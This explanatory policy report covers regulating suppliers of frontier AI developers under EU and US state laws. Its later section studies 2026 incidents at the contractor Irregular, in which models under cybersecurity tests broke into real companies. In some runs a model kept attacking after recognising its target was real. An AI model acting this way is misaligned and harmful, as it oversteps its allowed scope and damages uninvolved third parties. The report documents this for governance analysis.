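# Whether the suppliers of frontier AI companies should answer to regulators

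## Who supplies frontier AI developers, and what it means to regulate a supplier

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on suppliers, the outside firms that sell them things they use to build, test or run their models. Suppliers provide chips, data centers, rented computing power, training data, software and testing. Most of the law written for frontier AI places duties only on the developer. The question of whether regulators also need authority over suppliers arises because a supplier can suffer a security breach, hold evidence a regulator wants, or sell to a customer the government is trying to keep out, even when the developer has done nothing wrong.

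The AI supply chain is less orderly than its name suggests. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or owns whom. They found a network of several thousand organisations, with the same companies often filling several roles. Supplies still reach a developer in a rough order, beginning with chips.

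### From the chip to the test report

Nvidia and AMD design specialised processors for AI, and TSMC manufactures the most advanced designs with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Few companies can do this work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips below 20, which makes production comparatively easy to monitor. A chip company decides who gets scarce stock and what goes into the hardware, but it knows much less about what happens after the sale. US export rules, for instance, rely on someone being able to verify who ends up using a chip, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they provide no way to do so.

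The chips then need a building with power, cooling and network connections. A data-centre operator supplies these, and often the same company also rents out the machines inside. An operator that runs only the building cannot see what the machines compute, but it knows who enters and how much electricity the tenant uses. Electricity use helps indicate how much computing power a tenant has. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, uses OpenAI's disclosure of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to estimate the company's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of roughly 1.25 to 2.2 million. An operator can also cut the power, which stops all the tenant's computing in the building but cannot target a particular use.

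Compute providers rent out computing power, usually as a cloud service. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Some of these providers also run the developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over the machines involved.

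*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a cloud provider can see of its customer's work. A provider could probably use billing records and basic data on how its hardware is running to tell a large training run from a model answering users' requests, and to estimate how much computation each consumed. It would have to look directly at the customer's code and data to learn what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Providers can easily cut off an account, and already do, but shutting down one model among a customer's many workloads would require access that they do not normally have.

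Training-data suppliers, such as Scale AI and Mercor, produce or label the examples and practice tasks that models learn from. One firm may serve several rivals. The dataset built by Cen and colleagues lists Scale AI as preparing data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Less has been published about what these firms can see than about what cloud providers can see, but some of it can be inferred from the work they do. A supplier knows what its customer ordered, so it knows something about which abilities the customer is trying to train. It can also affect the resulting model, because mistakes or planted examples in its data enter training unless the developer catches them.

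Software components are the least visible layer. Developers build on libraries written by others, often volunteers, and those libraries depend on further libraries. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites an older count of more than 130 libraries underlying a single AI framework, Caffe. A library's author usually doesn't see how a developer uses it, yet controls code that runs inside the developer's systems. There may be no contract or payment between them, in which case "supplier" describes the relationship only loosely.

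The last group of suppliers is evaluators, outside organisations that test a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. To produce findings for the developer, an evaluator needs access to the model, sometimes before release, and it may also build and run the environment in which the model acts during the test. This can give a small firm a lot of responsibility, which has become a practical concern now that Irregular, a testing contractor, has been linked to incidents at four AI companies.

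A regulator would have to deal with more firms in some layers than in others. Cen and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all companies. The reciprocal of the index is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. It was about 18 for chips and computing power, in a network of 740 companies, and about 38 for data, in a network of 559. These are shares of publicly reported business relationships, with buyers counted alongside sellers, so they are only a loose guide to market power. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration. The comparison suggests that a regulator could cover much of the computing layer by dealing with a few named companies, and that the data layer would be harder to cover that way.

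This description fits developers that buy from outside, but several meet some or all of their needs in-house. Google designs its own AI chips and, by Epoch AI's count, held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI use computing capacity that their parent companies own. Google also rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes the largest cloud companies as simultaneously suppliers to, customers of, competitors of and investors in the same firms.

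If a lawmaker imposes a duty on any firm that "supplies" computing power to a developer, the duty reaches Microsoft's data centres when OpenAI uses them but may miss Google's when DeepMind does. The law on developers might close this gap, since Google is a developer too, but that law may concern models and barely cover data centre security. Heim and colleagues anticipated the problem. Their proposed rules would also cover computing power that a company provides to itself, so that it could not avoid them by not counting itself as a customer.

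### Why reach past the developer

The most obvious reason to regulate a supplier is that its own failure can cause harm. Brown gives a small example from software, in which researchers showed that a flaw in numpy, a widely used library for numerical work, could crash applications built on the AI framework TensorFlow, even though the people who built those applications had not made the mistake. Mercor's customers were similarly exposed to their supplier's failure when Mercor suffered a breach. When many developers use one supplier, a single failure could also harm all of them at once, a danger known as concentration risk.

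Holding a developer responsible for its choice of supplier makes sense where the developer can inspect the supplier's work and switch to another, as it perhaps can with a labelling firm. It makes less sense for a cloud provider that hosts most of a developer's machines, because moving would take a long time and the provider may be the larger company. It also does nothing about concentration risk, which no single customer can see because each developer knows only its own contract and not its competitors'.

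A supplier that poses no danger itself may still hold information or control that a regulator needs. Suppose the law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size. Heim and colleagues doubt that self-reporting will stay reliable as the incentives to obscure results grow. The regulator could check developers' reports against the compute provider's usage records, much as the authorities use a bank's records to follow a customer's money. The objection is that reporting on customers compromises their confidentiality and gives them a reason to switch providers, possibly to one in another country. Heim and colleagues treat the balance between confidentiality and risk as a central difficulty. Part of their answer is to limit the checks to the few companies that use computing power on a frontier scale.

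Other suppliers offer a way around a rule that applies to someone else. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, using performance thresholds to decide which chips count. A customer that cannot lawfully import such a chip might still rent time on one in a data centre abroad, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this among the evasions that the chip controls do not themselves prevent. Stricter duties on American developers would not help, since the transaction need not involve one. The cloud company is the only party to it that a US regulator could plausibly reach.

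These reasons can apply to the same company, and all of them probably apply to a large compute provider, but they call for different powers. A regulator worried about failure would need to set security standards and require prompt incident reports. A regulator that only wants to check what developers tell it could manage with access to the provider's records, without any say in how the provider runs its business.

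### Enforcement after the fact and supervision before it

American regulators already have some authority over these suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses, whatever they sell. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, although states differ on how far those laws protect business customers. Either could take action against a cloud company that lied about its security.

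The FTC has general enforcement power, meaning it can act against any business after a suspected breach of general law. The agency's own summary, FTC (2025), describes the process. Staff investigate and can demand documents, testimony and written answers. If the Commission then has "reason to believe" that a firm is breaking the law, it may issue a complaint or go to court. This may lead to an order to stop, and a firm that violates a final order owes civil penalties.

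The statute fits AI suppliers unevenly. A practice is "unfair" only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. An evaluator's careless security around an unreleased model is hard to judge by that test, because the injury is conjecture until something goes wrong. The statute also defines a corporation as a body organised for profit, which may put non-profit evaluators out of reach.

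Supervisory authority is the power to demand information, inspect and give directions as a matter of routine, without needing a suspect. The fullest account of it is *Regulatory Monitors* (2019) by Rory Van Loo, a law professor who helped set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that supervises lenders. The paper describes officials who regularly collect nonpublic information "without suspicion of wrongdoing", and compares them to police on patrol and enforcement lawyers to prosecutors. In some ways these officials have more freedom than police. Inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency can enter private premises without evidence of a violation if the visit is part of a neutral inspection plan. Some supervisors can press a company to change its internal procedures even where its conduct was not clearly illegal, for instance because its complaint handling would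 probably miss future violations.

The two kinds of power overlap somewhat. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission require companies to file annual or special reports and answer written questions, and the FTC says it may use this power for studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose. Van Loo (2019), in *The Missing Regulatory State*, argues on a similar basis that the agency has "untapped power to monitor emerging risks" in technology companies. So the FTC could already send questions to every large data supplier without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. But section 6(b) does not let the agency send in examiners or order a company to fix a problem. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024) proposes giving all agencies broad monitoring authority modelled on both section 6(b) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's powers of supervision, which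 implies that section 6(b) alone is not enough.

Supervision has drawbacks, as its advocates concede. Van Loo points out that the public mostly cannot observe supervisors' decisions, that courts often cannot review them, and that a president or agency head can quietly expand or weaken supervision. Frequent inspection is also a burden, and supervisors can use it as an informal punishment.

### Four forms of authority

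Lawmakers who decide to regulate suppliers can choose from four main forms of authority. A fictional company, Fellside Compute, shows how they differ. Fellside rents AI chips to three frontier developers and several hundred smaller customers. Intruders break into the network Fellside's staff use to manage its customers' machines. The same month, a company abroad asks to rent 20,000 advanced chips.

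Under a flow-down clause, a regulated company passes its own legal duties on to a supplier by contract. If the law requires developers to report serious security incidents, each of the three developers can write into its contract that Fellside must tell it of any intrusion within a day, and then pass the news to the regulator. Some companies already supervise suppliers for regulators. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, gives the example of Citibank, which by public mandate audits call centres for deceptive sales practices. But the regulator cannot order Fellside to do anything. If Fellside keeps quiet about an intrusion, the regulator can ask the developers why they did not supervise it better, and the developers can sue Fellside or stop buying from it. The protection also depends on the terms of the contract, and a developer that badly needs chips may accept weak ones.

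A direct supplier duty is one that Fellside owes to the regulator, whatever its contracts say. For example, a statute might require every firm that rents out more than a certain amount of computing power to report intrusions within three days. The regulator would then receive reports directly from Fellside and could penalise it for failing to report. The duty applies to every firm above the threshold, so nobody has to decide first that Fellside is important. Unless the statute also gives the regulator a power to inspect, the regulator learns only what Fellside chooses to report, and only after the intrusion.

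Designation is a formal decision that brings a named supplier under oversight because many others depend on it. To designate Fellside, the regulator would have to find that a failure at Fellside could disable three frontier developers at once. Its examiners could then ask for records, test whether Fellside can keep one customer's systems separate from another's, and order it to repair the management network before any intrusion occurs. This is full supervisory authority, and it requires staff who understand data centres. Designation does not cover a supplier that few depend on, however dangerous its work.

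Licensing particular sales would apply to the order from abroad. Fellside would need permission before renting out the 20,000 chips, and the government could refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as a limit on who may use them. The smaller customers' contracts would go ahead as before. This works only if the government can say in advance which sales are sensitive and Fellside knows who its customer really is. Licensing would not address the intrusion unless the government made good security a condition of the licence.

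## Frontier AI laws that place duties on the developer

If Fellside Compute were a real company, none of the four main frontier AI laws would require it to tell a regulator about the intrusion. The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois all place their duties on the company that develops the model. Other laws, such as cybersecurity rules, may apply to a compute provider, but the frontier AI laws mostly leave it to customers to oversee their suppliers.

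### Who counts as a developer

California was the first US state to pass such a law. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers face the heavier duties and the civil penalties.

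New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text of New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois' SB 315 became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, while large developers have another year before they need a published safety framework and an annual audit.

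The EU rules cover more companies because they apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the firm that developed it. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), all providers must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

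| Law | Whom it binds | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Model providers; incident reporting only for the most advanced models | "Without undue delay" | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
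| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

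A company that only rents out machines doesn't fit the American definitions of a developer, since its customer is the one using the computing power to train a model. Even a supplier that is also a frontier developer has no duties under these laws for its work as a supplier. If a breach at a Google data centre exposed a model that Anthropic was running there, SB 53 would not require Google to report it, because a developer has to report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models".

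### Whom the regulators can question

The American regulators mostly wait for others to send them information. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which reviews them and may pass them on to other authorities. SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect developers or their suppliers, or to demand documents from either. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking the Act, but could question Fellside only under some other law.

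New York's regulator has more discretion. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Each large developer must name contacts to receive the office's inquiries, and the office may also consider additional reporting requirements. It could probably use this power to make developers name their main suppliers or pass on any incident reports those suppliers send them. A rule that bound the suppliers themselves would be harder to defend, because the office's rules must implement the Act and the Act's duties fall on developers.

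Illinois relies more on auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent safety audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and must assess in its report the developer's internal controls, including how the developer's contractors carry them out. This comes closer to supervising suppliers than anything in the other two state laws. But the Act does not clearly entitle an auditor to see records that a supplier keeps for itself, such as a cloud provider's security logs.

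The Illinois Act places duties directly on the auditor, which is a supplier. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence and disclose conflicts of interest. But the penalties, including fines for skipping an audit, apply only to large frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine for an auditor that does the work badly.

None of these laws lets an official order that a dangerous system be stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that American state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, and that only seven of forty AI governance instruments from several countries contain binding requirements about stopping a system. It proposes an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure layer. This power would presumably cover cloud providers, in which case a regulator would need authority over a supplier even if it had done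 nothing wrong.

The European Commission has much stronger powers, but it too must direct them at the developer. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 allows the Commission to require documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The office also oversees some AI systems built on these models, including those built by the model's provider. None of these powers lets the Commission question a data-labelling firm or a company that rents out chips.

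The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The requests followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that they went to more than thirty companies, which the Commission did not name. One set of requests covered copyright and training content. According to Mondaq, the other covered the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and monitoring of models on the market, with a focus on protection against physical, human and AI-related risks.

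Much of that work happens at suppliers. A developer that rents its machines depends on the data-centre operator for physical protection, and outside firms carry out external evaluations. Article 55 of the Act makes the provider of an advanced model responsible for securing both the model and its physical infrastructure, so the Commission is entitled to ask the developer about a data centre the developer doesn't own. The developer can then ask its supplier, but the Commission has to rely on the developer to pass on the answer.

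The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) also concerns responsibility inside the developer. It interprets the part of the code accompanying the general-purpose rules that covers "who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk". Providers must assign people to oversee risks, own them, support and monitor their management, and provide assurance that it works. They must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. These requirements should make it easier to find out who inside a developer was supposed to check on Fellside, but they create no duty for Fellside.

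### The AI Act's compulsory supplier contract

Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does cover suppliers. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies an AI system, tools, services, components or processes for use in it to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The law thus makes a flow-down clause compulsory, and the provider can cite this requirement when a larger supplier is reluctant to help.

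However, Article 25(4) protects the makers of high-risk systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A frontier model in training has no such purpose yet, so the firms that supply its data and computing power generally fall outside the article. The article is more likely to apply to a frontier developer as the supplier. If a software company builds a credit-scoring system on a developer's model, the developer is the third party that must help the software company.

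A third party that makes tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, such as a volunteer who publishes a software library, does not need a written agreement. This exception does not cover general-purpose AI models.

These duties also will not apply for some time. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments passed in 2026, delayed the high-risk rules. Help Net Security reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for most systems and on 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products. Article 25(4) is one of the high-risk rules, so it should be delayed too.

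### What developers must disclose about their suppliers

Developers have to disclose very little about their suppliers. In all three states, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report that includes the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to name them. In its safety framework, the developer must also describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and test its safeguards. None of the three laws requires a developer to identify its compute providers or the firms that prepared its training data.

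The report on evaluators may also come late, because it is due when the developer deploys the model. Giving a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so an evaluator could have access to a powerful unreleased model for months before the public learned that any evaluator was involved.

New York and Illinois require large developers to file a separate disclosure statement with the state about their ownership. A privately held developer must list its addresses, its contacts and everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A cloud company with a stake that large would be listed as an owner, but the statement might not mention that it is also a supplier.

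The EU's summary of training content has a different purpose. According to Mondaq, the Commission wants it to let copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. A summary written for them may include a lot about where text and images came from without showing which firm labelled them or how well that firm protected its files.

### Incidents and whistleblowers at a supplier

None of the three state laws requires a supplier to report an incident. A supplier may report one voluntarily, through a channel that each state must provide for both developers and the public. The authorities must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. An engineer at Fellside who reported the intrusion this way would have no assurance that anyone would review the report.

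The engineer would also have little protection. California and Illinois forbid a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and from silencing them by contract. These employees are the ones responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Neither Act explicitly limits this group to the developer's own staff, so a lawyer might argue that a developer's confidentiality agreement cannot silence a risk assessor who works for an evaluator. But the ban on retaliation binds only the developer, so the evaluator could fire that person without breaking either Act.

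New York's final law has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included whistleblower protection and third-party audits. In California and Illinois, supplier staff may still be able to rely on general whistleblower laws, which the frontier Acts leave in place. Those laws may be less useful when an employee reports a danger but the supplier has not broken any law.

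### Can a developer answer for its suppliers?

There is a reasonable case for regulating only the developer. Developers choose their suppliers and negotiate the contracts, and they know far more about what their models can do than a labelling firm or a landlord does. Regulators also have limited staff, who can get to know a handful of large developers much better than hundreds of suppliers. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature comes close to this argument, although it does not discuss suppliers. It calls for a law that follows the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and observes that collective safety depends partly on frontier developers taking due care. The major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the legislature could build on that practice.

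New York's law fits this case less well because it preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or entity may be responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. The developer must still file its reports, but it is not automatically responsible for everything its suppliers do.

The problem is harder when only the supplier knows what happened. Suppose the intruders at Fellside copied an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. Fellside's engineers find the evidence in their logs, but the developer notices nothing because its systems kept working normally. Fellside tells no one because it is afraid of losing its three largest customers.

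In California, the developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but here it never discovers the theft. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours after it determines that an incident occurred or has enough facts to believe so, but only Fellside has those facts. If the developer has publicly claimed that its models are secure, the claim is now false, but all three laws excuse a false statement made reasonably and in good faith. The Commission could ask the developer about its security and get an honest but wrong answer. An auditor in Illinois could examine and approve the developer's controls. Neither the developer nor Fellside would have violated these laws' reporting rules, and no regulator would know that someone had stolen the model.

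Even if a supplier tells the developer that model weights have been stolen, state regulators may not find out. All three state laws treat the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Until then, the developer, like the supplier, can usually keep the theft to itself. Extending these laws to suppliers would not fix this, because the definition of an incident would still be too narrow.

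A defender of the current design would say that the developer should have required Fellside by contract to report intrusions and let the developer inspect its logs. The state laws encourage this a little. A large developer's framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights from outside parties, and the state can fine the developer for failing to follow its framework. If the developer promised in its framework to use only cloud providers that report intrusions within a day, the state could enforce that promise. But the developer writes the framework and can leave the promise out. The developer also cannot sue over an intrusion it never finds out about, so even a good contract has limited force if Fellside thinks it will lose more by reporting an intrusion than by hiding it.

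Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same difficulty at the other end of the supply chain, where the regulated company is a business such as a bank and the AI developer is one of its suppliers. They argue that commercial confidentiality often keeps knowledge of a risk with the supplier. They would leave the regulated company primarily responsible but also hold each supplier responsible according to what it contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells cloud services and AI, helped fund the research, so their call to regulate suppliers at least does not look like a favour to the funder.

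Reed and colleagues also identify risks that a reporting duty would miss. A supplier may not realise that it has created a problem, or the problem may appear only when someone combines components from different firms. In those cases, the developer is often better placed to find the fault. For instance, if a labelling firm unknowingly delivers data with planted examples, the developer can test the data before using it. But the developer cannot test for an intruder in its cloud provider's management network in the same way unless the provider gives it access.

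## The testing contractor behind incidents at four AI companies

Between January and July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during security tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. The tests should have taken place in sealed environments, but the models could reach the internet. Irregular is an Israeli firm that has raised $80 million from investors including Sequoia and Redpoint Ventures, according to TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*. AI companies hire it to find out how much damage a hacker could do with an unreleased model.

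For months, none of the developers caught the evaluator's mistakes, even though the models are theirs and Anthropic, at least, has the records of the tests.

### How the tests reached real companies

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find secret information hidden in a fictional company's simulated network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as thousands of simulations on several models, finished within 48 to 72 hours. In the tests that went wrong, some models strayed onto the real internet and found and attacked a real organisation, usually mistaking it for part of the exercise. One fictional company shared its name with a real website. Irregular normally checks invented names for such matches but missed this little-known site.

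Anthropic discovered the problem because of a separate incident at OpenAI, which had a different cause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its isolated tests and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins, which it groups into three cases.

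Four of the six runs affected the same company. The model took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it, including one belonging to a security company. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

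Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed anything. Irregular hadn't noticed the break-ins either. It says they were hard to spot because they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Anthropic's figures come to about one run in 23,500, which is consistent with Irregular's figure, although some of the runs Anthropic reviewed may not have been Irregular's.

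The other developers' cases were similar. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model exploited a real website, and that an unreleased version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information on a website and changed its database. Google's Gemini got into systems at three companies. The total number of victims is unclear because models from different developers attacked some of the same targets.

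| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January to early July | Models break into real systems during Irregular's tests |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic begins its review, stops its cybersecurity tests and finds three cases |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the victims |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its case; Meta confirms Irregular's involvement in its own the same week |
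| Later in August | Irregular publishes its account |
| September | Anthropic adds a fourth case, from January |
| 18 September | News breaks that Google has confirmed its case |

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were about managing a supplier rather than what the models can do. That is mostly right about the cause, since the models needed no special skill to get out. But the models' judgement mattered too, and regulating the contractor would not have fixed it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and it carried on. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's later assessment described biased reasoning and reckless behaviour by its models.

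### Where the accounts differ

Constantin dates the break-ins to May, which fits Google's case. But Anthropic originally dated its earliest case to April and later added one from January, and Meta's happened in early July. If these cases were all part of a single problem, it lasted about six months.

It is also not entirely clear when Irregular fixed the fault. In August the company said it had done so before the first public disclosure, on 30 July. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls, that Irregular corrected this the same day, and that time pressure had played a part. Both statements can be true if "the same day" means the day Irregular found out, apparently 27 July, but not if it means the day the fault first appeared.

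The companies describe the mistake differently. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says it will approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record, blamed "a testing-environment misconfiguration" by Irregular, and Constantin reports that it also spoke of a misunderstanding. Irregular says that internet access was unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need it because real attackers use the internet. TechRepublic treats the access as deliberate. Perhaps Irregular designed some scenarios to include internet access, while its customers assumed that all of them were isolated from the internet. This would explain why Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and agree on it with the customer, though it fits Lahav's account less well.

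Irregular says that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says that each of its three cases involved a different scenario. The Record quotes a critic named Woodward, who accuses Irregular of wordplay: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The distinction would matter under a reporting law, because Irregular might have owed only one report if the law required one per defect, while a requirement to report each break-in would have led to several reports, most of them probably from the developers.

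### Who had to tell whom

Until 23 July, nobody had a duty to report the break-ins, because nobody knew about them. A reporting law would have made no difference in those months unless it also required someone to look for break-ins.

By 24 July, Anthropic knew of all three cases. California's 15-day rule for reporting critical safety incidents was in force, but these break-ins probably did not qualify, since the term mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The harm was probably not serious enough to trigger the EU's reporting duty either. Neither Anthropic's first account nor Irregular's mentions a report to any regulator.

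From 27 July, Irregular could find out which other customers had used the faulty setup, whereas Anthropic could see only its own tests. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, and Constantin reports that it told the relevant developers in late July. No frontier AI law required it to tell them or a regulator. Its contracts may have required it to notify customers, but they are not public. In the United States, by contrast, suppliers of nuclear components must themselves report certain defects to the nuclear regulator.

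The victims were in the weakest position. If the rows in that database included personal data, data-breach laws may have required the company to notify the people affected, but it depended on Anthropic to tell it about the breach. Irregular wrote in August that it had made sure the affected parties knew, so the companies that Gemini entered may have heard well before the public did. Even so, Google's public confirmation came about seven weeks after Irregular's warnings, whereas Anthropic published a week after it began its review, and OpenAI six days after Irregular notified it.

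No American or European regulator appears to have had the authority to supervise Irregular on any of these dates. Neither the FTC nor the European Commission had the power to routinely inspect Irregular's test environments.

### The FTC inquiry

Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September but gave no details. The investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and "other artificial intelligence companies". That phrase could include Irregular, but the FTC has not confirmed that it does.

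On 14 October the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and will subpoena third-party organisations later. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes these third parties as "third-party AI companies". This reporting rests on one anonymous source, and neither outlet names Irregular.

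Even if Irregular receives a subpoena, it may only be a witness, because the FTC can collect evidence from one company about another. So far, the inquiry is only confirmed to cover developers, though suppliers may have to answer questions about them. A case against Irregular itself would also be awkward, because the investigation is about harm to consumers and Irregular sells its tests to AI companies. However, the FTC has looked at suppliers before. Keith mentions its 2024 inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, which was mainly about competition.

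### California's two auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, nine days before the news about Google, California enacted two laws on outside firms that assess AI. Lawmakers had introduced both bills in 2025, so neither began as a response to Irregular. AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register with the state. SB 813 lets auditors apply for official recognition of their expertise. It passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

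From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model "that are necessary for compliance with state law". An auditor that registers must tell the agency which California laws it audits under, what certifications it holds and what standards it applies. It must also give each client a report that includes any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, and keep its records for ten years.

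Most of the independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. A registered auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie, other than ordinary payment for the audit, would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It may not assess its own work. Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the client, and the auditor may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held a position with the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The auditor may not retaliate against an employee who reports a violation to the authorities.

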